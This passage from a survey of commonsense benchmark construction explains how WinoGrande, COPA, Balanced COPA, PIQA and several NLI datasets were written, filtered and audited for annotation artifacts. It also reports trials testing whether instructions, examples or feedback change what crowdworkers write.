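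Filtering could also reverse a cue. If the classifiers favour the last noun, they get one twin right and the other wrong, and AFLite deletes the one they got right. In most of the remaining twins, the last noun is then the wrong answer, and a model could learn to avoid it. Later rounds should remove the reversed cue, because they train new classifiers on the questions that are left. Models trained only on the filtered set score at chance level, which also suggests that no easy cue survived in either direction.

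Splitting the twins also prevents researchers from using a stricter scoring rule that gives credit only when a system gets both sentences right. Under that rule, random guessing earns 25% instead of 50%, and a system that ignores the changed word earns nothing.

Kocijan and colleagues say that many sentences in the filtered set don't meet Levesque's conditions, though they give no count. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which "had terrible nerves recently". "Anxiety" and "nerves" go together in any large body of text, so this breaks the rule that three people had checked. AFLite probably missed it because the association occurs in too few questions to form a pattern. Another sentence contains its own answer. It says that a waiter can't cover the round tables with the square tablecloths, and asks whether the tables or the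 tablecloths "were square".

Kocijan and colleagues report that in 2021 Elazar and colleagues attributed the progress on Winograd schemas to lenient evaluation, artifacts that had survived attempts to remove them, and knowledge that had leaked in from large training sets. When Elazar's team changed the task, the training and the scoring to correct for this, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. The team studied only models trained on labelled examples, so their explanation may not hold for later models that had no such training. In the same year, a system called UNICORN scored 91.2% on WinoGrande, close to the human level.

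Researchers can also restore some balance to a dataset after it has been written. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that swaps the two names in an item. "Bob collapsed on the sidewalk. Soon he saw Carl coming to help" makes just as much sense with the names swapped, and the answer to who was ill should change with them. The swap works for 131 of the 273 original items, and a system that gives the same name after it was not basing its answer on the story.

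### COPA's authoring guidelines

COPA dates from 2011 and tests cause and effect. In one example from Gordon's *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, a man broke his toe, and the possible causes are "He got a hole in his sock" and "He dropped a hammer on his foot". COPA has 1,000 items, half for development and half for testing. Researchers relied on written guidelines to write them, and did not use crowdworkers, pair the items or filter them.

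The most important guideline here concerns the wrong option. Roemmele and Gordon (2024) explain in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* that the writer first composes two events with a clear causal link, which become the premise and the right option. The wrong option should relate to the premise in meaning or time but have no obvious causal link to it. They call this the hardest part to write. It was meant to impede "purely associative methods", a phrase that Goodwin, Rink and colleagues (2012) quote in *UTDHLT* from the original COPA paper. To vary the topics, the writers started from randomly chosen blog stories and from subject terms in a Library of Congress thesaurus, much as WinoGrande's workers later started from an anchor word.

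Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 7*, had two people answer all 1,000 COPA items and replaced the 26 on which the two disagreed. A clear answer was therefore a hard requirement. The wrong option was also supposed to be related to the premise, but this rule was soft, and some items follow it more closely than others. When a man loses his balance on a ladder, the options are that he "fell off the ladder" or "climbed up the ladder", which both fit the scene. When a girl receives a trophy, the options are that she "won a spelling bee" or "made a new friend", and making a friend has little to do with trophies.

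Systems that only measured how often words occur near each other scored between 58.8% and 65.4% in 2011 and 2012. The guideline kept these systems from solving the test but didn't lower their scores to chance, which is 50%. Lowering them further may not have been possible, because causes and their effects do appear together in stories, so word counts contain some information about the world.

### Words that mark the right option

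In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa on COPA's options without the premises, and it picked the right option 59.6% of the time. The simpler classifier that Schwartz and colleagues had tried on COPA barely beat chance. As with the Story Cloze Test, a stronger model got more items right from the options alone.

Kavumba and colleagues then looked for single words that could be responsible. A word's "coverage" is the share of all items in which it appears in only one of the two options, and its "productivity" is how often that option is the right one. These are the v and q in the formula for leftover cues, 0.5 + v × (q − 0.5), which gives the accuracy a guesser could get from that word alone. "The" and "to" appear more often in the wrong option, so for these the guesser picks the option without the word.

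| Word | Coverage | Productivity | Score of a guesser who uses only this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 21.2% | 57.5% | 51.6% |
| the | 17.0% | 38.8% | 51.9% |
| to | 16.4% | 40.2% | 51.6% |
| was | 11.0% | 61.8% | 51.3% |
| in | 9.4% | 55.3% | 50.5% |

Following any one of these words would raise accuracy by less than two percentage points. If the five never overlapped, following all of them would give about 57%, so RoBERTa must have used other cues as well. Some of these figures may also be due to chance. The word "a" separates the options in only 106 items, and a 57.5% split could easily occur by chance in a sample that small. The 59.6% is stronger evidence because it comes from 500 test items that RoBERTa had not trained on.

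No guideline would have prevented this. Someone writing a single item can't follow a rule that right options must not contain "a" more often than wrong ones, and nobody would have thought of such a rule.

### Making each option right once

Balanced COPA's remedy works without knowing the cues. For each of the 500 development items, which other researchers use as training data, it adds a mirrored item with the same options and a new premise that makes the wrong option right. In one original item, a woman hums to herself, and the right cause is "She was in a good mood" rather than "She was nervous". In the mirrored item, the woman trembles, and the right cause is that she was nervous. Every option is now right once and wrong once, so every word in the options has a productivity of exactly 50%, and a guesser who can't see the premise scores 50% with any method. The task format guarantees this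 balance as long as each new premise makes the other option right, so the balance is a hard rule in the strictest sense.

Five fluent English speakers with a background in language processing wrote the premises. Their other guidelines were soft. They were to reuse as many words of the old premise as possible, match its length and style, and avoid slang, words that appear in the options, and any direct association between the premise and the right option. The last two guidelines matter because, even with mirroring, a system that relies on word association can get both items right. "Trembled" suggests "nervous", for example, much as "race car" suggests "fast".

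The new items are slightly less clear. By majority vote, crowdworkers answered all 100 sampled original items correctly and 97 of 100 from the balanced set, but agreement among them fell from 0.97 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Some premises are easy to misread. In one original item, a package arrives in the mail and arouses the narrator's curiosity. The mirrored premise is "I received someone's package", and a reader who skips over "someone's" won't see why the narrator takes it to the post office.

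### BERT used the cues more than RoBERTa

Kavumba and colleagues split COPA's 500 test items into 190 easy ones, which RoBERTa had answered correctly without the premise in all three training runs, and 310 hard ones. They then trained BERT and RoBERTa, this time with premises, on either the original or the balanced items.

| Model | Training items | All test items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
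| BERT | 500 original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | 500 balanced | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT | 1,000 balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | 500 original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

BERT's overall score hardly changed, but its correct answers came from different items. After training on the original set, BERT scored 12 points higher on easy items than on hard ones. Training on the same number of balanced items reduced the gap to 4 points, and training on all 1,000 nearly eliminated it. BERT had evidently relied on the cues but could do much of the task without them.

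RoBERTa started with a gap of 6.3 points, which also closed. Kavumba and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa does not appear to rely on superficial cues, although they say elsewhere that its gap still suggests some reliance. The safer reading seems to be that it relies on them less than BERT does. With 500 balanced items, RoBERTa lost about four points on the easy items. RoBERTa was also the model that had first exposed the cues.

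They also report that balanced training improves performance on hard items, but the improvement is clear only with the full set of 1,000, which doubles the amount of training data. With the same amount of data, BERT gained 0.9 points on the hard items and RoBERTa 0.1, both well within the variation between training runs.

The 500 test items have no mirrored partners, so Balanced COPA changes what a model can learn from the training data but not which cues help on the test. That change matters less for newer models that don't train on COPA's development half. Roemmele and Gordon gave Llama 2 70B four solved examples in the prompt, and it answered 97.6% of the test items correctly. Four examples are far too few to show that the word "a" appears more often in correct options. But the test items have been online for years, and Roemmele and Gordon can't rule out that the model was trained on them.

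## PIQA: subtle wrong answers and no expert knowledge

Writers for Balanced COPA kept both options and changed the premise, while each writer for PIQA, another benchmark from 2019, kept the question and changed a right answer to make it wrong. PIQA tests physical common sense, or what people know about everyday objects and how they behave. In one item, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the options are to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, or to do the same with a tin can. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in *PIQA*, wanted subtle wrong answers that non-experts could still spot. The two options in most items are worded very similarly, but this didn't make the items harder for the best model of the time.

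### What the writer saw

The researchers first asked crowdworkers for a task and a tool, with no other prompt. People mostly thought of forks, knives, hammers and drills, and rarely of the shower curtains or sidewalk chalk they might also have at home. So the final form linked to a page on instructables.com, where users post instructions for do-it-yourself projects. The paper's example is a page on making three products from one sock.

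The form told workers to glance at the page and write down two tasks that it made them think of, without summarising it. For each task they filled in three boxes:

- a physical goal
- a solution, meaning what they would tell someone who wanted to achieve the goal
- a "trick", meaning a similar answer that would lead the person to make a mistake

The goal had to make sense by itself and require physical knowledge. The trick, or wrong answer, had to be subtle, and the form gave swapping cooking oil for motor oil as an example of what to avoid. Writers also had to avoid terms or references that required background knowledge from the page.

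This last rule is narrower than a ban on specialist knowledge. It protects a reader who hasn't seen the sock page, but a woodworking term every carpenter knows would not clearly break it. The form includes nothing about length.

### Which rules had a check

On the form, all of these were requests. The enforced steps came before and after the writing.

Workers had to pass a qualification test before they could write items. The test showed them pairs of goals and solutions, some well constructed and some underspecified, and they had to tell which were well formed more than 80% of the time. Passing shows that a worker can recognise a clear item, but not that they can write a subtle wrong answer.

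Other workers then checked the items for correctness, in batches of several thousand. Bisk and colleagues removed items with low agreement and excluded workers who often disagreed with the rest. Finally, they ran AFLite, the filter from WinoGrande, using a BERT model trained on 5,000 of the items. They don't report how many items each step removed. About 16,000 items remained for training, 2,000 for development and 3,000 for testing.

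The human check may have worked against the request for subtlety. A trick that fools some of the checkers lowers agreement and puts the item at risk of removal, while the motor oil trick would get perfect agreement. AFLite favored subtlety by deleting items that are easy to predict, but only those that are easy for BERT. It also affected the ranking of models. BERT scored 66.8% on the test, below the 69.2% of OpenAI's first GPT, although BERT did better on most other benchmarks. Bisk and colleagues say this is unsurprising because the dataset was built to be adversarial to BERT.

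### Using disagreement to find expert knowledge

The agreement check indirectly enforced the ban on specialist knowledge. Bisk and colleagues report that the items it removed were often correct but required expert knowledge, such as special woodworking terms. They were content to lose these items because such knowledge isn't common sense.

The check works because people who don't know a term have to guess, and their guesses often differ. How well it works depends on the cutoff, meaning how many checkers must pick the keyed answer for an item to be kept. If three checkers all guess on a two-option item, all three will pick the keyed answer one time in eight, and at least two will pick it half the time. Requiring unanimity would therefore remove seven-eighths of such items, while requiring a majority would remove only half. Bisk and colleagues don't report the number of checkers or the cutoff.

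Agreement among the checkers was the hard rule. The ban on expert knowledge was hard only where a lack of that knowledge made checkers disagree. An item that required expertise could survive if a couple of checkers knew woodworking, or if the wrong answer sounded wrong even to people who didn't know the term. An item could also fail for other reasons, such as an ambiguous goal, an incorrect answer key or a very convincing wrong answer. One clear advantage of the method is that nobody has to decide in advance what an ordinary adult knows.

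Some items that needed outside knowledge still made it into the dataset. Bisk and colleagues read through the errors on the development set and found that some apparent mistakes were correct, but it took a web search to verify this. They give no count and do not make clear whether the apparent mistakes were in the answer key or in people's answers, but either way common sense alone was not enough to settle these items.

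### Similar datasets and similar options

Right and wrong solutions both average 21.3 words, and their length distributions are nearly identical. They also share at least 85% of their vocabulary, whether one counts nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

Both figures compare all the right solutions with all the wrong ones, so they don't show that the two options within an item are alike. For example, three items could have right and wrong solutions of 20 and 10 words, 30 and 20 words, and 10 and 30 words. The right and wrong solutions then have the same set of lengths, but the two options differ in length in every item, and someone who always picks the longer one gets two out of three right. The figure for shared vocabulary has the same weakness. If "spoon" appears in a right solution about soup and a wrong one about gardening, it counts as overlap, although it could give away the answer both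 times.

Edit distance compares the two solutions within an item by counting the words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. In about 60% of PIQA items, the distance is one or two words. Each edit changes the length by at most one word, so the solutions in these items differ in length by at most two words, the limit that writers of the Story Cloze revision were asked to keep. PIQA's writers kept within it without a length rule because the easiest way to write a similar wrong answer was to alter the right one.

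*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, a later audit by Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), found that the shorter option in a PIQA item is on average 8% shorter than the longer one, a difference of less than two words for a typical solution. The right answer is the longer option in 24% of items and the shorter one in 30%. If the rest are ties, always picking the shorter option would score 53%, against 50% for chance, so length helps a guesser very little.

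### Closer options were not harder for RoBERTa

Bisk and colleagues grouped the development items by the edit distance between solutions and measured the accuracy of RoBERTa, their best model, on each group. Items were generally somewhat harder when the solutions differed more, although one might expect similar solutions to be harder to tell apart.

One possible reason is that RoBERTa was trained to predict hidden words in sentences. Choosing between two solutions that differ in one word is close to that exercise, because the model only has to pick the word that fits better. Two different plans share little text, so the model has to compare them as a whole.

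The distant pairs may also be less clear. In one item, the goal is to set all the clocks in a house accurately. One solution has somebody stand at a solar clock and yell out the time while another person checks each clock indoors, and the other is to replace the wind-up clocks with digital ones. Bisk and colleagues give this as an example of an item where both answers may be technically correct but one is more convenient. People might find such items harder too, but the paper gives no human scores by edit distance. AFLite could also have contributed. Rewriting a whole solution leaves more room for stylistic giveaways, and if the filter deleted the distant pairs with obvious ones, the remaining distant pairs would be unusually hard.

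The writers chose how far each trick departed from their own solution, so the effect of distance can't be separated from the effects of topic, solution length and kind of trick. Separating them would require a close and a distant trick for the same goal. RoBERTa's results are evidence against assuming that a smaller edit makes an item harder, but they don't show that moving the options further apart would make it harder.

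On items whose solutions differ in a single word, RoBERTa's accuracy seems to have depended a good deal on the word. It scored 90% when the word was "spoon", 75% when it was "water" and 66% when it was "freeze", but was nearly at chance for "before", "after", "top" and "bottom". Bisk and colleagues suggest that spoons are easy because the usual replacements, such as forks and knives, are sharp or have prongs, whereas water has many uses and possible substitutes.

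These figures are rough. The training set has about 300 "water" items. If they are equally common in the development set, it has only about 35, and chance would move the score by about seven points. The 75% would then be hard to distinguish from RoBERTa's overall 79.2% on that set.

### What a one-word edit tests

Bisk and colleagues argue that if two solutions differ in a single phrase, the item must by definition test understanding of that phrase. Some of their items support this. In one, the two solutions for removing a strawberry's stem differ only in whether to push a straw through the fruit from the top or from the bottom. The reader has to picture the fruit and the straw to choose between them, and RoBERTa chose the wrong answer.

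In another item, the goal is to make a hard-shelled taco, and the options are to put the filling "into" or "onto" the shell. A reader can answer by knowing the shape of a taco shell, or just by having seen the usual English phrase. So although the edit isolates one word, a correct answer doesn't show that the reader understands the physics.

One-word edits can also make an item test careful reading. The strawberry solutions are each more than twenty words long, and someone who skims them could easily miss the difference. The interface therefore had a "diff" button that highlighted where the solutions differed, and it substantially improved workers' accuracy and speed. So part of the difficulty for people had been finding the change rather than applying physical common sense.

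Writers also took shortcuts, such as adding a negation or changing a number. Unlike the Story Cloze revision, PIQA's form didn't ban simple negations.

### How much the options give away

Bisk and colleagues don't report an options-only test, but Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) ran one in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They tested Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and five smaller versions, none of which had been trained on PIQA's items. For each item, they counted the option to whose words the model assigned a higher average probability as its answer, first without the goal and then with it.

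| Parameters | Options only | With the goal | Gain from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 60.2% | 62.6% | 2.4 points |
| 117 million | 62.1% | 65.5% | 3.4 points |
| 400 million | 65.9% | 70.9% | 5.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 68.4% | 74.4% | 6.0 points |
| 7 billion | 70.0% | 77.4% | 7.4 points |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 73.2% | 80.5% | 7.3 points |

Always choosing the longest answer did about as well as chance, so length doesn't explain these scores. Even the smallest model got 60% without the goal, although the two answers are closely worded and the dataset was filtered with AFLite. Scores rose by about three points from 7 billion to 280 billion parameters, both with and without the goal. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are also better at exploiting surface cues, and that the gain from the goal is the better measure of common sense.

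That is probably too strict for PIQA, because someone who knows how things work can judge many options without seeing the goal. In the paper's opening example, the goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. The right solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go. In the wrong one, the person keeps pushing, "which creates suction", but pushing doesn't create suction, whatever the goal is. Other options repeat the goal. Two solutions about muffin pans, one using paper liners and the other grease and flour, both explain that the point is to protect the nonstick finish, so hiding the goal removes almost no information.

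Results from TruthfulQA, another common-sense benchmark, fit this reading. In the 2026 audit by Balepur and colleagues, models solved 83% of its items from the options alone, but only 6% of the items counted as having shortcuts, because the models could usually infer the question. Close wording hasn't stopped models from answering without the question on other benchmarks either. *Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts* (2025) introduced a similar two-option benchmark in which most pairs differ very little, but models scored between 67% and 72% from the options alone.

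Writing the trick by altering the solution does seem to have left one artifact. Chizhov and colleagues had a small language model check the answers for grammar problems and typos, and it flagged 13% of the right answers and 34% of the wrong ones. A guesser who avoids the flagged option when only one is flagged, and otherwise picks at random, would have an expected score of 0.5 + (0.34 − 0.13)/2, or about 60%. The real advantage may be smaller, since a small model might also flag a grammatical sentence that describes something odd. Grammar also can't fully explain how models find the right answer without the question. In the English part of *Global PIQA*, Chizhov and colleagues found a gap of only three points between right and wrong answers, yet the model they tested still got about 80% of the 100 items right without the question.

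### Scores then and now

In 2019, RoBERTa scored 77.1% on the test set, and people scored 94.9% on the development set. The human score is based on the majority vote of workers who had scored at least 90% on the qualification test, and it covers only items that had passed the agreement check. A typical person answering alone would probably do worse.

Bisk and colleagues thought that models trained on large amounts of web text might eventually pass that mark, and wrote that matching people this way was "very much *not the point*". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that 29% of PIQA items overlapped with the training data and that the score was three points lower on the rest. The drop doesn't prove that GPT-3 had memorised anything, because items that closely follow a web page may be easier anyway. But the rule against background knowledge from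 the page worked only for readers who hadn't seen the page, and GPT-3's training data included some of the pages that PIQA's writers had used.

Ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere, most of them from 2025, averaged about 91% on PIQA in Balepur and colleagues' audit. That leaves little room to separate strong models, and developers now use PIQA mainly to compare small ones. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, lists scores between about 76% and 82% for small open models that have not been trained as chatbots. On the 1,838 public development items, chance alone moves a score in that range by about one point, so many of the differences between these models are too small to mean much.

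## Crowdsourcing trials: do instructions, examples or feedback change what people write?

Every writer for PIQA filled in the same form, so we can't tell from the items what people would have written on a different one. A few research teams have tested this by giving groups of writers different instructions or feedback for the same task. Most of these trials grew out of problems with SNLI, a 2015 dataset whose writers fell into habits that gave away the answers. Several changes weakened such habits or made the items harder, while others took time and money without any measurable benefit.

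### A true, a possible and a false caption

SNLI is a natural language inference dataset, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. About 2,500 crowdworkers contributed to it, according to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), the paper that introduced it. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Researchers call the original caption the premise and each new one a hypothesis. A model labels each pair of premise and hypothesis as entailment (true), neutral (possible) or contradiction (false).

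The instructions came with an example. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch".

A worker in a hurry can meet each request with a simple trick. Leaving out details makes a true sentence, adding a purpose makes a possible one, and denying the caption makes a false one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of turning "A boy in a large pool" into "Nobody is in a pool". This is a valid contradiction, but in the data the paper used, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction, so a model can learn the label from those two words.

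In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured such habits with a hypothesis-only test. Like an options-only test, it hides part of the item, so a classifier sees the new sentence (the hypothesis) but not the caption. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. A system would score 67% if it could determine the label from the hypothesis in half the items and gave the most common label to the rest. On MultiNLI, a successor with premises from many kinds of text, the classifier scored about 53%.

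Besides negation, the words "sleeping" and "cat" were cues for contradiction. "Sleeping" rules out almost any activity, and "cat" probably appeared because so many of the photos showed dogs. Length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

Gururangan and colleagues doubted that deleting the easy items would solve the problem, because deletion can reverse a cue. They preferred to balance cues across the labels, and suggested experimenting with the prompts and training that workers receive. WinoGrande's later filter also risked reversing cues.

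### When the example becomes the rule

Gururangan and colleagues also noticed that the example in SNLI's instructions contains "animals" and "outdoors", leaves out the number of dogs and adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". In the finished data, each of these features helps predict the label. The researchers think the example "likely primed" the workers, which is plausible, but workers describing photos of dogs in fields might have chosen the same words without it.

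In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in 14 benchmarks. They read the examples in each benchmark's original instructions (about eight examples on average) and searched by hand for repeated phrases of at least two words. After merging similar phrases, they took the most frequent one as the dominant pattern and counted how often it occurred in the collected items. The table shows results for eight of the benchmarks and the average for all 14.

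| Benchmark | Dominant pattern | Instruction examples | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (durations) | "How long did", "How long was" etc. | 100% | none | 87.6% |
| WinoGrande | "because the", "but the" etc. | 73.7% | 63.4% | 63.1% |
| ClariQ | "Are you", "Would you", "Do you" | 72.2% | 85.1% | 89.0% |
| DROP | "How many yards", "How many points" etc. | 70.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
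| PIQA | "How do", "How can" | 66.7% | 43.7% | 42.9% |
| ROPES | "Which is", "Which would" etc. | 42.9% | 74.1% | 20.7% |
| Quoref | "What is the name", "What was the full name" etc. | 36.4% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| HybridQA | "Which is", "Which was" etc. | 29.4% | 25.7% | 15.1% |
| Average of all 14 | | 72.7% | 59% | 62% |

These shares can't show that the examples caused the pattern. "How long" is an obvious way to ask about a duration, whatever the instructions contain. In ROPES, the pattern is more than three times as common in the training items as in the test items, so something besides the examples must have contributed.

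Parmar and colleagues ran a small trial with ten graduate students, who wrote five questions for each of two tasks. When the instructions included examples, 68% of the questions about duration used "how long", compared with 38% when they didn't. For Quoref, which tests whether a reader can work out who or what a text refers to, 32% of the questions used "What is the name" with examples and 8% without. The percentages are consistent with 50 questions per condition, which would mean all ten students writing five questions each. The same students may therefore have written both sets, and the first set could have influenced the second.

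Still, the differences are large. A question about duration can be worded in many ways, but all three examples in MC-TACO's instructions contained "how long did", and writers who saw examples produced far fewer kinds of question than writers who did not. An example can therefore restrict what people write more than the surrounding instructions do, even though nobody intended or enforced it as a rule.

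The effect on models is less clear. Parmar and colleagues trained several models on seven of the benchmarks and scored how closely their answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. When trained only on items with the dominant pattern, the smaller models in the main comparison averaged 55.9 on test items with the pattern and 42.2 on the others. Training on all the items narrowed the gap, with averages of 56.4 and 52.4. On DROP, a benchmark of numerical reasoning, the gap disappeared, so the lower scores there had come from narrow training data rather than harder questions.

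Parmar and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to these patterns. This holds for the larger version of Google's T5, which lost only 2.6% on items without the pattern after training on all the data. But both sizes of Facebook's similar model, BART, lost about 10%.

### Starting from an existing sentence

Comparing benchmarks can't show which part of the instructions mattered, because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, source texts, pay and workers. A trial can hold these constant and vary only the protocol, the procedure that writers follow. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, compared five protocols for writing inference data, collecting 8,500 training examples with each:

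- **Base:** Annotators wrote three hypotheses in empty boxes, as for SNLI and MultiNLI.
- **Paragraph:** The premise was a whole paragraph instead of a sentence.
- **EditPremise:** Each box already contained a copy of the premise, which annotators edited.
- **EditOther:** Each box contained a different but similar sentence from Wikipedia.
- **Contrast:** Annotators saw a second, similar premise. They wrote one sentence that was true only of the original premise and one that was false only of the original.

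The measures were RoBERTa's accuracy on each protocol's own data, with and without the premise, and its average score on eight other language tasks after training on that data. Without this training, it averaged 67.3 on those eight tasks.

| Protocol | With the premise | Hypothesis only | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 84.8% | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| Paragraph | 78.3% | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| EditPremise | 82.9% | 40.4% | 69.6 |
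| EditOther | 82.5% | 45.1% | 70.3 |
| Contrast (two labels) | 91.6% | 56.9% | 69.2 |

Editing the premise removed most of the clues that gave away the label in the hypothesis alone. Hypothesis-only accuracy fell by 17.5 points, to within about seven points of chance, while accuracy with the premise fell by only two points. In the Base data, 231 of the 255 hypotheses containing "never" were contradictions, and no word in EditPremise was nearly as strongly associated with a label. All three hypotheses started from the same words, much as the edited endings did in the Story Cloze revision. Annotators were free to delete the text in the boxes, so the effect came from a convenient starting point, not a hard rule.

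All the annotators also received regular feedback that discouraged systematic patterns, such as making true sentences shorter than false ones. Sentences written under Base still gave away a good deal about their labels, which suggests that reminders alone did not remove the habits people fall into when they write from scratch. The 19 annotators worked through the protocols one after another, about ten on each, and had received less feedback when they did Base, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Nobody checked the labels a second time, so the trial has no measure of human agreement.

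Bowman and colleagues mainly wanted better training data, but Base helped RoBERTa more on the other tasks than any of the four alternatives did. They suggest that empty boxes encourage a useful kind of creativity and that the artifacts are a tolerable side effect. Artifacts are less tolerable in a benchmark because they distort the scores.

In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) paired existing sentences automatically instead of having workers write them, and paid workers only to label the pairs. The same budget bought about twice as many examples, but workers agreed less on the labels, and word overlap between the two sentences became a much stronger cue to the label. Models trained on these pairs did no better overall than models trained on written ones.

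### Feedback from experts and from other workers

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to four protocols for writing reading comprehension questions. Each worker wrote two four-option questions per passage. All workers were instructed to write tempting distractors and to limit the words that the options shared with the passage.

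The Baseline group only wrote questions. The Justification group also explained each question in one to three sentences, including what made it challenging. The Crowd and Expert groups had a tutorial and three practice rounds. After each round, the workers received feedback and the weakest had to leave. Three researchers graded the Expert group's questions. In the Crowd group, the best workers took over the grading after the first round.

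Each protocol produced about 1,500 questions, and ten people answered each question in a sample of 500. The table covers the sampled questions that passed validation. The gap is the difference between human and model accuracy on questions where people agreed unanimously.

| Protocol | Humans | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's gap | UnifiedQA's gap | Without the question | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
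| Baseline | 95.9% | 87.2% | 7.0 | 2.9 | 69.9% | 34.9% |
| Justification | 95.5% | 86.7% | 5.5 | 2.9 | 57.9% | 33.9% |
| Crowd | 94.8% | 83.5% | 9.7 | 1.4 | 57.7% | 35.2% |
| Expert | 92.8% | 80.6% | 13.9 | 6.7 | 52.0% | 35.7% |

*The last two columns come from a RoBERTa model trained and tested on each protocol's full set.*

Expert feedback made the questions harder for RoBERTa, even when people readily agreed on the answers. UnifiedQA, a stronger model, also did worse on those questions, but each protocol had only 271 to 340 of them, so much of that difference could be due to chance. Some of the added difficulty probably came from ambiguity, since agreement among people fell from 0.81 for Baseline to 0.67 for Expert.

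Asking for explanations did not widen the gap between people and models. In a sample of 100 explanations, about 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates, nearly all of them empty remarks such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". Nobody graded the explanations or tied pay to their quality, so workers could meet the request by pasting the same sentence each time.

Feedback from other workers was also less effective than feedback from experts, and it cost more, at $5 per question compared with $3.76 for the Expert protocol. The worker-graders agreed with one another much less than the experts did (0.33 compared with 0.65). The Crowd group's largest gain in difficulty came right after its only round of expert grading.

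The Expert questions may be harder because the feedback taught people to write better, or because the best writers remained. The trial can't separate these explanations, since only a fifth of the workers who completed the tutorial reached the final round.

Neither process removed length as a clue to the answer. The right option tended to be longer in all four groups, and choosing by length alone would score 34.2% on the Baseline questions and 34.3% on the Expert ones, compared with 25% for chance. RoBERTa scored only slightly higher when given just the options. The experts graded clarity, how closely one had to read, creativity and the quality of the distractors, but not length, and the clue remained after three rounds of their feedback, although a short script could have found it.

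### Banned words and optional challenges

In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested rules that changed as the data came in. They divided crowdworkers into three groups, matched on a writing test: 37 in a baseline group, 30 who received guidance from linguists, and 32 who could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom. Each group wrote 3,500 inference examples a week for five weeks.

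After each week, five researchers trained in linguistics looked for patterns in the new examples. They banned the words that most strongly predicted each label, adding five to seven per round, but only for examples with that label. The ban was mandatory, although the paper describes no filter that rejected sentences containing banned words. The researchers also offered a bonus of five to ten cents for optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that shared no content words with the premise.

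Workers attempted the optional challenges in 28.6% of examples, and in 21.2% if they had the chatroom. Concrete challenges were more popular than abstract ones. In the group without the chatroom, the most popular challenge was to use a banned word under a different label. This balances a cue across labels, as Gururangan and colleagues had recommended.

RoBERTa's score on the baseline group's examples rose from 84% in the first week, before any of the new rules, to 87% by the end. Its score stayed at 82% on the examples written with the linguists' guidance and fell from 86% to 84% on those from the chatroom group. The baseline examples had therefore become easier, while the rules had kept the linguist-guided examples at the same difficulty and made the chatroom group's slightly harder. Human agreement was 0.71 for the baseline group and about 0.64 for the other two.

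Hypothesis-only accuracy rose in all three groups as the training data grew, but rose less under the linguists' rules. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and in all three groups the hypothesis alone still gave clues to the correct label. Models trained on the new data did no better on examples from other sources. The chatroom had no measurable benefit and raised the cost per example from 31% to 59% above the baseline.

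The linguists also checked hypothesis length every week. Length did not differ by label or group, so they never made a rule about it.

### The same ban with a bonus or a penalty

In the linguist trial, workers faced the mandatory ban and the optional challenges together, so the results can't show which helped. In *OCNLI*, Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) come closer to comparing different levels of pressure to follow the same rule. They hired 145 students to write a Chinese counterpart of MultiNLI and first asked them for three hypotheses per label instead of one, hoping they would run out of easy ideas. Many contradictions still relied on negation.

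They then tried two remedies. In one version of the instructions, they promised a bonus for varied work, including contradictions without a negative word. The other version allowed a negative word in only one of the three contradictions, and the researchers checked sentences at random and paid less for violations. They didn't reject sentences for breaking either rule, so both rules were soft, but the second had a clear limit and a penalty.

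Before these changes, 721 of the 912 hypotheses containing the usual word for "no" were contradictions. With the bonus, that word was no longer among the three strongest cues, but the words for "any" and "ever", which often accompany negation, still were. With the limit, "only" replaced all of these in the top three, as writers followed the rule but found another easy way to make a sentence false. Of the 216 hypotheses containing one form of "only", 179 were contradictions.

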